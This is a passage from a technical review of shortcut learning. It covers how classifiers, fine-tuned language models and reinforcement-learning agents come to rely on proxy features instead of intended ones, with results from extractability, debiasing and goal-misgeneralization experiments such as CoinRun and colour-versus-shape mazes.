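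The evidence comes from one small network with two hidden layers, trained on one family of simple images. A high correlation also means only that the predicted and observed sizes rise together in nearly fixed proportion, not that they are equal. The experiments were limited to small networks and simple images because measuring the costs took so many training runs, so the method would probably require too much computation for a large model.

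The theory also considers only rules that use entirely separate features. It therefore predicts a sudden switch, but the networks changed gradually and used both features near the transition. On natural data, where many features are partly reliable and overlap, there may be no single dominant feature to predict.

The researchers suggest that pretraining reduces the model cost of complex features, so a network can adopt them with less data. They didn't test this, but it would explain why the pretrained ResNet-18 used the animal's species while the one trained from scratch used fur colour.

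### How counterexamples affect learning speed

The compression theory predicts where training ends, but not how long it takes. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, measured how a proxy delays the learning of the intended feature. Their inputs were strings of digits, each +1 or −1. The intended feature was the parity of one group of digits and the proxy was the parity of another. They controlled each feature's complexity by changing the number of digits in its group, and trained a two-layer network on fresh examples at every step.

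Simpler proxies delayed learning of the intended feature longer, but even a proxy almost as complex as that feature caused a delay. Making the proxy more reliable had little effect up to a point, after which training time rose sharply. With 1% counterexamples, the network still eventually learned the intended feature perfectly.

Qiu and colleagues explain part of the delay with a short calculation. Suppose that one part of the network has fully learned the proxy. As in the earlier example with 5% counterexamples, the remaining error is c on ordinary examples and 1 − c on counterexamples, where c is the counter-evidence rate. Weighted by how common each kind is, the average is 2c(1 − c). Without a proxy, it would be ½ at the start of training. The proxy therefore multiplies the learning signal for the intended feature by

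4c(1 − c)

This factor is 0.96 with 40% counterexamples, 0.36 with 10% and 0.04 with 1%. Training would take about 1.04, 2.8 and 25 times as long, so the formula predicts that training time rises slowly and then steeply as counterexamples become rarer, much like the threshold in the experiments. Qiu and colleagues suggest two other causes. A proxy starts with the stronger learning signal only if it agrees with the label often enough, and parts of the network that have learned a very reliable proxy are harder to change.

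When the counterexamples fall from 5% to 1%, the single-neuron formula of LaBonte and Muthukumar gives a slowdown of about 3 times instead of 4.8. In their model, a more reliable proxy also increases the neuron's output weight, which partly offsets the weaker signal.

Both formulas suggest that the number of counterexamples matters more than their rate. Under Qiu and colleagues' formula, halving c when it is already small roughly doubles the training time. If every step uses fresh examples, the network therefore sees about the same number of counterexamples before it learns the intended feature. If the dataset is fixed, the network sees the same counterexamples repeatedly and may memorize them instead of learning the feature.

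The share of counterexamples also affects whether the network keeps the proxy after learning the intended feature. With about 40% counterexamples, the network gradually lost its representation of the proxy as it learned the intended feature, but with far fewer it kept that representation even after long training. The loss that Qiu and colleagues use for this stage helps explain why. With 5% counterexamples, the best score for the proxy alone is about 2.9, and that score falls only to about 1.5 as the network becomes very confident in the intended feature. The proxy no longer decides the answer on inputs where the network has this confidence, but it could on new inputs where the intended feature is hard to detect.

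A network doesn't always learn the proxy before the intended feature. When Qiu and colleagues also tested staircase functions, which a network can learn one digit at a time, the network learned parts of both features simultaneously. This is a problem for methods that train a network briefly and treat its errors as likely counterexamples. For two such methods, the overlap between the flagged examples and the real counterexamples in the staircase data was less than 50% of all the examples in either group.

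## Tests of extractability in fine-tuned language models

Researchers can choose how hard each feature is to extract when they create artificial data, but they have to measure this in real sentences. Lovering and colleagues tested whether such measurements predict the behavior of fine-tuned language models. They hypothesized that a model's use of the intended feature depends on how extractable that feature is compared with the proxy, and on how many counterexamples the training data contain. If the intended feature is relatively easy to extract, a few counterexamples should be enough for the model to adopt it.

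They compare the two features using their description lengths, the number of bits it takes to encode each feature's labels:

relative extractability = description length of the proxy / description length of the intended feature

A ratio above 1 means that the intended feature is the easier of the two.

### Four kinds of example

Lovering and colleagues divide the possible examples into four groups, depending on which features are present.

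| | Intended feature present | Intended feature absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Proxy present** | "both": label 1, in training | "proxy only": label 0, added in varying amounts |
| **Proxy absent** | "intended only": label 1, never in training | "neither": label 0, in training |

Each experiment starts with equal numbers of "both" and "neither" examples, so the two features predict the label equally well. The researchers then add "proxy only" examples as counterexamples, at rates of 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. In the language and code example, this would mean adding Spanish prose but never English code. They chose this design because real datasets usually contain such counterexamples to a heuristic.

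In this design, the intended feature never appears without the proxy in training, so the rule "both features are present" fits every training example as well as "the intended feature is present" does. Distinguishing these rules requires a test on "intended only" examples, however many counterexamples the training data contains.

### Number sequences

The cleanest test used the researchers' artificial sequences of ten numbers and a small recurrent network (an LSTM), which reads a sequence one item at a time. The proxy was always the presence of the number 2, which took about 0.4 kilobits to encode. They tried four intended features. The easiest was the presence of the number 1, at 0.29 kilobits. The others were a duplicate at the start of the sequence (176 kilobits), two equal neighbours anywhere in it (242 kilobits), and equal first and last numbers (398 kilobits).

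With the easiest feature, the network made no errors on any of the four groups once 0.1% of the training examples (200 of 200,000) were counterexamples. The network failed to adopt the hardest feature even when counterexamples made up a large part of the training set.

The networks learned to detect the harder features when the number 2 was also present. They failed on sequences that had the intended feature without the 2, as a network would if it had learned that both must be present.

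This experiment compares one easy feature with three that took hundreds of times as many bits, so it provides little evidence about smaller differences. The final version of *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pretrained Models* acknowledges that more features with a wider spread would make the result more solid. A later paper, *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, reuses the four groups and deliberately includes an extreme pair. In that pair, the proxy is a dash at the start of the text, and the intended feature is whether the first 11 tokens contain an even number of spaces, which a model can hardly extract.

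### Twenty grammar datasets

For the main test, Lovering and colleagues generated English sentences from templates and fine-tuned models to separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The intended feature was always one of three grammatical rules:

- A verb must agree with its subject ("the girls are playing", not "the girls is playing").
- Words such as "ever" need a suitable context, such as a negation ("no girl ever played", not "a girl ever played").
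- A verb can lack its object only in certain constructions ("I know what you recognized", not "I know that you recognized").

The proxies were simpler properties that co-occurred with grammatical sentences in training, such as greater length, particular words, the present tense or singular nouns. Combining rules, proxies and easier or harder templates gave 20 datasets, each with its own ratio of description lengths.

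The researchers fine-tuned four pretrained transformers (BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2) and an LSTM that used GloVe, a fixed set of word vectors. Each training set started with 2,000 sentences, so a rate of 0.1% meant two counterexamples. They repeated every run with three random seeds.

For each dataset, they recorded the lowest counter-evidence rate at which the model's F-score exceeded 0.99. The F-score reaches 1 only if a model accepts every grammatical sentence and rejects every ungrammatical one. They then ranked the 20 datasets by this rate and by relative extractability, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated rankings and −1 for opposite rankings. The hypothesis predicts a negative correlation, because intended features that are easier to extract should need fewer counterexamples.

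The correlation was negative for all five models, from −0.82 for BERT to −0.50 for GPT-2. When the intended feature was clearly easier to extract than the proxy, the models used it even without counterexamples in the training data to favor it.

In the final version, the researchers replaced the threshold with a simpler outcome, the F-score averaged over all counter-evidence rates and groups of examples. A higher average means the model uses the intended feature more readily, so the predicted correlation is now positive. The table shows both versions. The last two columns use the description length of one feature instead of the ratio.

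| Model | Ratio and threshold rate | Ratio and average F-score | Intended feature's length and average F-score | Proxy's length and average F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | 0.79 | −0.72 | 0.65 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | 0.83 | −0.26 | 0.80 |
| T5 | −0.67 | 0.57 | −0.91 | 0.04 |
| GloVe with an LSTM | −0.58 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | 0.73 | −0.56 | 0.55 |

The relationship held for the four transformers after the change of outcome, but it nearly disappeared for the GloVe network. That network could learn the intended feature in isolation in only 11 of the 20 datasets, and for most of those it needed counterexamples at the maximum rate of 50%, so there was little variation to predict. The GloVe network's correlation was also close to zero (0.02) when the researchers went back to the threshold rate but measured extractability by the area under the loss curve on validation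 data, a measure closely related to description length. The transformers' correlations with that measure were between −0.56 and −0.81.

The differences between the transformers probably don't mean much. With 20 datasets, a rough 95% interval runs from −0.59 to −0.93 for BERT's first correlation and from −0.07 to −0.77 for GPT-2's. The datasets also aren't independent, since they share three rules and a few proxies.

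### Why the ratio usually does better

BERT needed 292 bits for the intended feature in two datasets, but the proxy took 15 bits in the first and 313 in the second. The first dataset paired the rule about "ever" with the proxy that all nouns were singular, and the second paired a rule about missing objects with the presence of particular words. The ratios of proxy bits to intended bits are 0.05 and 1.07, so the proxy is much easier to extract than the intended feature in the first dataset and about equally easy in the second. A forecast based on the intended feature alone would treat the datasets as equally difficult.

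The ratio's advantage is smaller than this example suggests. For RoBERTa, the proxy's length predicts the average F-score almost as well as the ratio does. For T5, the intended feature's length predicts it better than the ratio does, with a correlation of −0.91. The difference between the two lengths does at least as well as the ratio for three of the four transformers, and its correlation for BERT reaches 0.96. So the evidence supports comparing the two features, but it doesn't show that dividing their lengths is the right way to do it.

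Some of the correlation can also be expected from the experiment's design. The researchers measured the extractability of the intended feature by training a model to tell "both" sentences from "proxy only" ones, the same distinction a model has to learn from the counterexamples in the main run. A model that needs many labelled sentences to learn it in one setting will probably need many in the other. The "probe" and "behaviour" measurements are therefore more alike than their names suggest, though the forecast could still have failed because the proxy already explains most of the labels in the main run.

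The test sets for the grammar datasets contained no "intended only" sentences, so a model that accepted a sentence only when the rule and the proxy both held would have passed. A model with an F-score above 0.99 therefore no longer relies on the proxy alone, but it may still use it.

Lovering and colleagues do not claim a causal link between a feature's extractability and a model's use of it, and some third property could explain both. For instance, if attending to a pattern often helped the model predict its pretraining text, that might make the pattern easy to extract and the model quick to use it.

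### One score per feature

The experiment with Spanish code and English prose is part of a larger 2026 study, which tested both missing cells. The researchers defined 37 yes-or-no features of text, including language, the presence of code, formality, emotional tone, lying, and inserted marks such as a random string of characters. They could build a full grid for 663 of the 666 possible pairs. For each of these they ran two contests, one with the features correlated in each direction (Spanish code against English prose, then English code against Spanish prose), for a total of 1,326. Nearly all of the main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model.

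Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each had the intended features. Both classes drew on the same pool of topics. The researchers then trained classifiers in three ways. They fine-tuned the whole model to answer "X" or "Y" after reading the passage, fitted a linear probe to the unmodified model's activations averaged over the passage, and fitted a probe to the activations at the *decision token*, the point where the model is about to answer.

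They measured each contest's outcome in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability the classifier gives to one answer. Suppose a classifier gives a Spanish essay a 99% probability of belonging with the Spanish code, and an English program a 90% probability of belonging with the English prose. Both answers group the texts by language, with log-odds of 4.6 and 2.2, so language wins the contest by their average, 3.4.

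The researchers then looked for one number per feature, its *strength*, such that

margin of A over B ≈ strength of A − strength of B

Chess players' ratings are fitted to the results of past games in a similar way. If language had a strength of 9 and code a strength of 2, the difference of 7 means language should win with a probability of about 99.9%. Only the differences matter, so adding a constant to all 37 strengths doesn't change the probabilities.

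To test the scores, the researchers left out one pair of features at a time, fitted the strengths to all the other pairs and predicted the winner of the missing one. The predictions were right for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with the probe. The contests were also consistent with each other, since when A beat B and B beat C, A beat C 98.4% of the time with fine-tuning and 99.7% with the probe. Passage length predicted the winner only 53% of the time and topic 50%, so neither explains the result. A predictor based on which words occur did better, at about 67%, which is unsurprising because some features, such as language, change most of the vocabulary.

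Summarizing more than a thousand contests with 37 numbers is a stronger result than the correlations over 20 grammar datasets. But the study had an unusual weakness, because an AI system ran most of the experiments under human direction and nobody reviewed the code in detail. According to the write-up, the work is slightly less rigorous than the usual interim progress report. The human author thinks it is more likely than not that at least one of the conclusions is wrong, but puts the chance that the overall story is correct at about 80%. The author worries most about how the passages were generated.

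### What the scores reveal

Features that run through a whole passage tended to be strong, and language and leetspeak (spelling with digits in place of letters) were among the strongest. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy and a writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest. Training a lie detector on lies that also differ in style from the truthful examples is therefore likely to produce a style detector. In one contest between emotional tone and lying, the fine-tuned model confidently grouped an emotionally flat passage of entirely false sentences with the truthful ones, because the truthful training passages were also flat.

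All of these weak features did better when fine-tuning used Qwen3.6-27B, a model about 16 times as large, and harmfulness gained the most. The rankings were otherwise fairly stable across models. In tests on 100 pairs, the probe's ranking correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with the rankings from four other models, and the fine-tuning ranking correlated at 0.82 to 0.92.

Across the 37 features, the strengths measured by the averaged probe and by fine-tuning had a Spearman correlation of only 0.63. Short inserted marks account for much of the gap. A single odd string barely changes an average over a whole passage, but a fine-tuned model can learn to detect it. A designer who plans to fine-tune therefore can't rely on a probe's ranking, even one from the same model.

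Intensity also affected fine-tuning and the probe differently. When the researchers made the losing feature more extreme, for example by turning every sentence into an obvious lie, fine-tuning moved towards it by 3.7 on average and the probe by 0.22. This reversed 58% of the close fine-tuning contests but only one of 663 probe contests. None of the decisive fine-tuning contests, with margins of 10 to 30, reversed.

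**Naming the feature helps fine-tuning.** The basic prompt mentions only two unnamed categories. Adding an instruction to sort by a particular feature moved fine-tuning towards that feature in most cases, including most of those where it had been losing. For example, if the prompt asks the model to sort code from prose, the fine-tuned model learns to do so. Some of the strongest features, such as leetspeak, did worse when named, perhaps because they had little left to gain. In the larger model, naming worked even for lying. The averaged probe's results hardly changed, although the instruction came before the passage and so could have affected the activations. The instruction seems to change the model's answer without much changing how it represents the text.

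The same passages, labels and starting model can lead to different classifiers depending on one sentence in the prompt, which is a problem for any forecast made from the features alone.

**Reversing the correlation between two features can change which one the model learns, so a feature's strength isn't all that matters.** When the researchers fine-tuned the model to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones, it learned mood, but when they trained it to separate confident, sad passages from hedged, happy ones, it learned confidence. The same kind of reversal occurred with sycophancy and hedging. Reversals were more common when the model represented the two features similarly, but some similar pairs didn't reverse, and the researchers found no rule that predicts which pairs will.

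When two features had similar strengths, about 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a classifier that gave the same answer to nearly every passage and used neither feature. Repeating a run with another seed sometimes changed which feature the classifier used. The scores can be used to identify such pairs in advance, but not to predict the outcome of a single run.

The researchers also tried to break the correlation with counterexamples. The number of counterexamples mattered more than their share of the training set, which is consistent with the compression and learning-speed formulas. In another test, they completely filled one of the two missing cells with examples whose labels followed the weaker feature, then tested on the other. This is the design of Lovering and colleagues with the final test included. The extra cell shifted almost every pair towards the intended feature, typically by 10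 to 20, but the classifier handled the remaining cell correctly in only 69% of cases. It usually kept following the stronger proxy when the gap in strength was larger than about 12.7, and most of the failures involved lying and similar behaviours.

### Forecasting a feature that has no score

A feature has no score until it has been in a contest. When the researchers left out a pair, both of its features still had scores from about 35 other opponents, so the 92.4% measures how well the scores forecast a new pairing of known features. It doesn't apply to a new feature, such as whether a text flatters its reader in Portuguese, until someone has run contests for that feature, and each contest requires passages from the missing cells.

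The mean activation difference could fill this gap, because measuring it requires no contests. For the averaged probe, a short calculation shows why it should work. Suppose Spanish shifts a passage's average activation by a vector a and English by −a, while code shifts it by b and prose by −b. Spanish code is then centred on a + b and English prose on −(a + b), and a simple probe scores each passage along the direction that joins them. A Spanish essay lies at a − b, so its score is

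(a + b) · (a − b) = |a|² − |b|²

Whenever language shifts the activations further than code does, the score is positive and the probe sorts the essay by language. The score is one number for language minus one number for code, which is the form used to fit the strengths. For example, if language shifts the activations by 3 and code shifts them by 1, the score is 3² − 1² = 8.

Training on English code and Spanish prose instead gives the direction a − b. Spanish code then has the same score of |a|² − |b|², so reversing the correlation can't change which feature dominates. This fits the finding that reversals occurred almost only with fine-tuning. In practice the scores match only approximately, because features don't add up perfectly, but differences in average activation described the probe's strengths well.

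For fine-tuning, the activation difference averaged over the passage predicts strength less well (Spearman correlation 0.63) than the difference at the decision token (0.85). One possible reason is that by the decision token the model has gathered information from the whole passage, including short marks that an average would dilute.

If the two quantities roughly follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.85 would put about 83% of pairs of features in the right order, compared with 72% for a correlation of 0.63. These estimates are well above chance but below the 92.4% for the fitted scores. The study relates activation difference to the strengths of the same 37 features, but doesn't use it to predict the winners for features left out of the analysis.

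### Extractability after training

All these forecasts use measurements made before the main training run. After training, a model doesn't necessarily rely on an extractable proxy. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) probed BERT models trained to avoid known proxies and found that the proxies were more extractable from most of these models than from ordinary ones.

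The methods they tested all train a weak model to capture the proxy and use its answers to adjust the training of the main model. One of them, *debiased focal loss*, multiplies the main model's loss on each example by

(1 − q)^γ

where q is the probability that the weak model gives to the correct label and γ is a setting. If the weak model is 90% confident in a correct answer and γ is 2, that example counts for only 1% of its usual weight. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples that the proxy gets wrong or can't settle.

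Mendelson and Belinkov then trained a linear probe to recognize sentence pairs with full word overlap and computed its *compression*, the uniform code length divided by the prequential description length. Higher compression means the feature is easier to extract. The table shows some of their results for MNLI, averaged over five seeds. The last column gives accuracy on the HANS pairs that break the overlap rule.

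| Model | Compression of word overlap | Accuracy when the overlap rule fails |
|---|---|---|
| BERT with random weights | 1.4 | not tested |
| Pretrained BERT | 1.9 | not tested |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 38.9% |
| Product of experts, small weak model | 3.6 | 63.5% |
| Confidence regularization | 4.6 | 53.2% |
| Debiased focal loss, small weak model | 4.8 | 75.3% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made word overlap easier to extract. Every debiasing method made it easier still, but also made the model less likely to follow the overlap rule. Strengthening the debiasing by raising γ from 1 to 4 further increased compression, the measure of extractability. Nine probes for other linguistic properties, such as verb tense, found little difference between debiased models and ordinary fine-tuned ones, so debiasing had not made linguistic properties easier to extract in general.

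Robustness and extractability were positively correlated in six of seven combinations of proxy and dataset, with coefficients from 0.29 to 0.76. The exception was negation words in MNLI, at −0.26. Each correlation covers only six to eight models, so the values are imprecise. On SNLI, another collection of sentence pairs, two methods made the model more robust without making word overlap any more extractable than ordinary fine-tuning did.

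*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) offers a partial explanation. Some proxies carry information that a model needs for the task anyway, while others, such as a pair of exclamation marks, are irrelevant to it. Word overlap between two sentences is of the first kind, because it helps determine whether one implies the other, even though full overlap doesn't guarantee it. In the paper's experiments on artificial data, a needed proxy stayed extractable even when it was uncorrelated with the label, but an irrelevant proxy became less extractable as its correlation with the label weakened. A model that has learned to handle word overlap correctly may therefore still need to represent it.

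Lovering and colleagues measured both features in the pretrained model and predicted the outcome of fine-tuning, while Mendelson and Belinkov measured only the proxy, in the finished model. Their results are therefore compatible. But Mendelson and Belinkov's results mean that a designer can't check whether debiasing has worked by probing for the proxy.

### Alignment with the task

Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, proposes measuring a different quantity in the trained model. At each layer, he fits one linear probe for the task label and another for the proxy, then takes the absolute cosine of the angle between the two probe directions. This is 0 if the directions are at right angles and 1 if they lie along the same line. The idea is that a proxy does harm when its direction overlaps with the one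 the model uses for the task, regardless of how easy the proxy is to decode.

Singh fine-tuned two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, on film reviews and on MNLI. In one set of reviews, the negative reviews were in capitals and the positive ones in lower case. In another, positive reviews began with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:". In MNLI, the proxy was a high share of words in common between the premise and the hypothesis. The table shows results for training sets where the proxy matched the label in 99% of examples, before and after Singh added a penalty on the alignment. The gap is the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, on a test set where the proxy is absent or unrelated to the label.

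| Proxy | Model | Gap without the penalty | Accuracy without the proxy's help | The same, with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Llama | 30.2 | 69.6% | 79.6% |
| Capitals | Gemma | 37.4 | 61.2% | 71.2% |
| Shared words | Llama | 15.0 | 80.2% | 90.2% |
| Shared words | Gemma | 13.0 | 81.3% | 91.3% |
| Speaker label | Llama | 14.0 | 86.0% | 85.8% |
| Speaker label | Gemma | 11.5 | 88.2% | 88.0% |

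A probe could read the speaker label almost perfectly, but the label's alignment with sentiment was below 0.01, compared with 0.28 and 0.23 for capitals. The label also did less damage than capitals, and the penalty made no difference to it. Singh concludes that alignment matters more than decodability.

The results show that two highly decodable proxies can cause very different amounts of harm, but they are weaker evidence that alignment explains the difference. With Llama, the speaker label caused nearly as large a gap as shared words did, despite having almost no alignment. In another set of runs, with 2,000 reviews instead of 10,000, the speaker label's gap was about 30 points, twice that of shared words. The main runs use a single random seed. The paper describes its plots of further seeds as additional runs, but the plots are labeled "illustrative". All four improvements from the penalty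 are exactly 10.0 percentage points, which would be a surprising coincidence in independent experiments. Until someone repeats the work, it is better to treat alignment as a plausible hypothesis than as an established alternative to extractability.

Alignment also can't yet replace extractability in a forecast, because Singh measured it during and after fine-tuning on the biased data. Measuring the angle between two features in the pretrained model would allow a fairer comparison. In the 37-feature study, reversals were more common between features that the model represented similarly. This suggests that the angle has some influence, but it wasn't enough to predict which pairs would reverse.

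## Which cue reinforcement learning agents pursue

Training gives a fine-tuned language model the correct label for every example, including those where the proxy is wrong, but it gives a reinforcement learning agent only the rewards for its own actions. Agents therefore get evidence against a proxy differently, so some of the mechanisms behind a classifier's choice of proxy may not apply to them.

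### Learning from reward instead of labels

Suppose a path forks, with a coin on the left and the end of the level on the right. An agent that has learned to run right turns right and gets no reward. Unless it sometimes turns left, it cannot learn that turning left is rewarded.

This signal can be weak. Suppose the agent turns left with probability p and the coin is worth 1, so the expected reward is also p. If p depends on a score m through the classifier's formula, 1/(1 + e^(−m)), then the expected reward increases with m at a rate of p(1 − p). For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, the corresponding signal is 1 − p.

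| Probability of the right choice | Classifier's signal | Agent's signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

In the top row, the learner has followed the proxy and is confidently wrong. The classifier gets its strongest signal in this case, but the agent gets almost none because it rarely tries the alternative. The problem is worse when reward depends on a series of choices. An agent that must make ten correct turns, and gets each right half the time, will earn the reward on average once in 1,024 attempts.

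Like the tree-chopping agent, an agent that always runs right shapes its own training data, because it gets little practice anywhere but the right-hand end of levels. The cue it follows must also guide a whole course of action. The agent can use "right" as a cue at every step, but it can steer by a coin only while the coin is in view.

Some of the earlier mechanisms should also apply to reinforcement learning agents. Agents that play from images use the same kinds of convolutional network as image classifiers, so the same features should be easy for both to extract. Something like gradient starvation should also occur, since the signal in the table vanishes once the agent almost always succeeds. If the proxy earns full reward in every training level, the agent never sees evidence against it.

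The effect of large learning rates is less likely to carry over to reinforcement learning. Barsbey and colleagues attribute the effect to confident mistakes on counterexamples, which come to dominate the loss, but the table shows that such mistakes barely affect an agent. Description length is also harder to apply, because it measures how many bits it takes to encode the labels, and an agent has no labels.

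### CoinRun

In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO, a standard method that makes actions more likely when they lead to more reward than expected. Training lasted 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end. The agents generally kept running right when the coin was elsewhere.

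The researchers then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the training levels. When 2% of levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents missed it much less often, and higher percentages reduced misses further.

"Run right" failed in fewer than 2% of the training levels, because a randomly placed coin often lies in the agent's path. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) tested a baseline that only cycles through three rightward moves, and this baseline collected the coin 55.5% of the time. If the same rate held in the training levels of Langosco and colleagues, "run right" failed in less than 1% of them.

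Accidental contact also makes it hard to measure how much an agent relies on the coin. In the same test, a trained agent collected the coin in 59.1% of levels, only 3.6 percentage points more than the baseline, possibly because it avoided monsters and lava. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would touch an invisible coin. Even their agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level touched it somewhat more often than this, so the coin may have had a slight influence.

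They also propose a formal test of whether an agent that earns little reward is pursuing the wrong goal or has just failed. The test compares the probability of the agent's path if it were pursuing some goal with the probability if it were following a simple rule that reacts to whatever is in front of it. In a small grid world, a path to the goal's old location was far more probable if the agent was pursuing a goal, while a path that mostly wandered at random was slightly more probable under the simple rule. But they scripted these paths themselves, and they note that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

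### Two proxies in one agent

PPO trains two outputs, an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that estimates future reward. In Langosco and colleagues' agents, both used the same convolutional network to process the image but adopted different proxies.

The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and highest just in front of the end wall, where the coin had been in training. Whether a coin was visible made no clear difference. To see whether the actor was also heading for the wall, the researchers made the wall passable. If the wall had been its goal, the actor would have stopped there or come back, but it ran straight through all 114 times it reached it.

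This difference makes sense because the two outputs serve different purposes. The wall helps predict reward, since the agent usually gets the coin soon after reaching it. Moving right is almost always the correct action, so the actor needs the image only to avoid obstacles. A ranking of visual features by extractability could miss the actor's proxy, because "right" isn't a feature of the image.

### Places and keys

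An agent can also adopt a location as its proxy. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner, varying the region's size from 1 to 16. As the region grew, the agents did better on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

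Modest variation worked better in CoinRun. Shah and colleagues spread the coin over the rightmost 20% of each level in training, and the agent then collected coins placed anywhere. One possible reason is that the agent always starts on the left, so the rule "run right until you see the coin" fits the training levels and still works when the coin is closer to the start. In a maze, the rule "go to the corner, then look for the cheese" also fits the training levels, but it fails when the cheese isn't on the way.

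In another game, keys open chests, and only opening a chest earns reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it tried to reach the keys shown in its on-screen inventory, which it was already carrying.

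The researchers suggest that keys became a proxy partly because the agent encounters them more often than it earns reward. A frequent event gives the agent more chances to learn than a rare one, even if both are equally easy to see. This advantage has no direct counterpart in a classifier, because a classifier gets a label for every example.

### Colour or shape

The last of these experiments involved only visual cues. The mouse learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a random position, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, leaving out those where it had to cross the red line to get there. Colour therefore seemed more salient than shape, meaning that it had more influence on the agent's choices in new environments. This would match the preference for colour that Scimeca and colleagues found in image classifiers.

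Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found several problems with this interpretation. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels but shrinks it to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking made lines disappear about half the time and gems about 20% of the time. The agent often couldn't have chosen the red line because the line wasn't in its input. The gem and the training line were also different shades of yellow, and the red line contained a few yellow pixels.

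They built a simpler version without these flaws, using pure colours and small mazes with no dead ends, so the agent could always reach either object without crossing the other. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents.

A competent agent may step on one object by accident on its way to the other. To measure how often this happens, the researchers made one object invisible, and an agent touched it in about 20% of mazes before reaching the yellow line. They therefore treated picking an object first 80% of the time as a full preference for it. Under this assumption, an agent that headed for the gem in a share q of mazes would reach it first in a share

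0.8q + 0.2(1 − q)

An observed rate of 65% would then mean that the agent headed for the gem 75% of the time.

### A preference for a channel

The researchers trained 100 agents to find a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the training mazes. They tested each agent on the same 1,000 new mazes. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment, though several had no preference. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line over the gem. If the agents simply preferred yellow, or colour over shape, it shouldn't have mattered whether the line was red or green.

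The agent's input explains the difference. The network receives an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow combines high red and high green. The table shows how the objects appear against a black background.

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training goal) | bright | bright | invisible |
| Yellow gem | bright | bright | invisible |
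| Red line | bright | invisible | invisible |
| Green line | invisible | bright | invisible |

An agent can find the yellow line by detecting brightness in the red channel, the green channel or both. An agent that uses only the green channel can't detect a red line, so it goes to the gem. One that uses only the red channel goes to the gem when the line is green. An apparent preference for yellow over red can therefore come from using the green channel.

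Shape probably still plays some part. To an agent that uses only the green channel, the green line and the yellow gem are equally bright, so brightness can't explain why many agents chose the line.

With the game's usual textured backgrounds, the tests with red and green lines gave different results. The researchers suspected that the textures made objects stand out more in some channels than in others, so they trained 100 new agents on a plain black background. The two tests then gave much more similar results.

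These agents also chose between a red and a green line, as a rough measure of which channel each one used. They split about evenly, and many had no strong preference. A regression on this choice explained 56% of the variation in how strongly the agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line (a correlation of about 0.75). Channel use therefore accounts for much of the apparent colour preference but leaves a lot of the variation unexplained. Both preferences came from tests on trained agents, so the regression isn't a prediction made before training.

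One result contradicts the simplest version of this account. The researchers trained 100 agents to find a red line on a black background. Because the line was visible only in the red channel, they expected the agents to choose a yellow line over a red gem. Instead, the agents split roughly evenly, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They note elsewhere that agents trained on red lines seemed to avoid green and blue ones, perhaps treating them as walls. Some agents might have avoided the yellow line for the same reason, since yellow contains green, but nobody has tested this.

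To predict which cue an agent will follow, a designer therefore has to measure salience in the numbers that reach the network. What people see as a single yellow cue was two cues for these agents, and a line that people could see clearly was sometimes missing from the input. Colour also isn't always more salient than shape for agents. Brown and Young (2026) studied a different set of mazes in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* and found that shape tended to matter more.

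### Different seeds, different goals

In Scimeca and colleagues' experiments, classifiers favoured the visual cues in the same order across ten random starts, but in the maze experiments, changing only the seed could change whether a competent agent preferred the green line or the yellow gem. The experiments also used different kinds of cues. Colour was much easier than shape for the classifiers to learn, whereas a yellow line on a black background is equally bright in the red and green channels. A salience measure based on brightness would be equal for both channels, so it couldn't predict which one a particular agent would use. The starting weights might already favour one channel, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek didn't test for this.

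To look for rarer differences, researchers trained 512 agents to find a white line, which appears in all three color channels, on a black background. They then gave each agent 11 choices between two objects. Only one competent agent, Agent-439, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Two others didn't prefer the original white line to a yellow one, so they seemed to ignore the blue channel. Another took longer than a randomly moving agent when both lines were visible in only one channel each.

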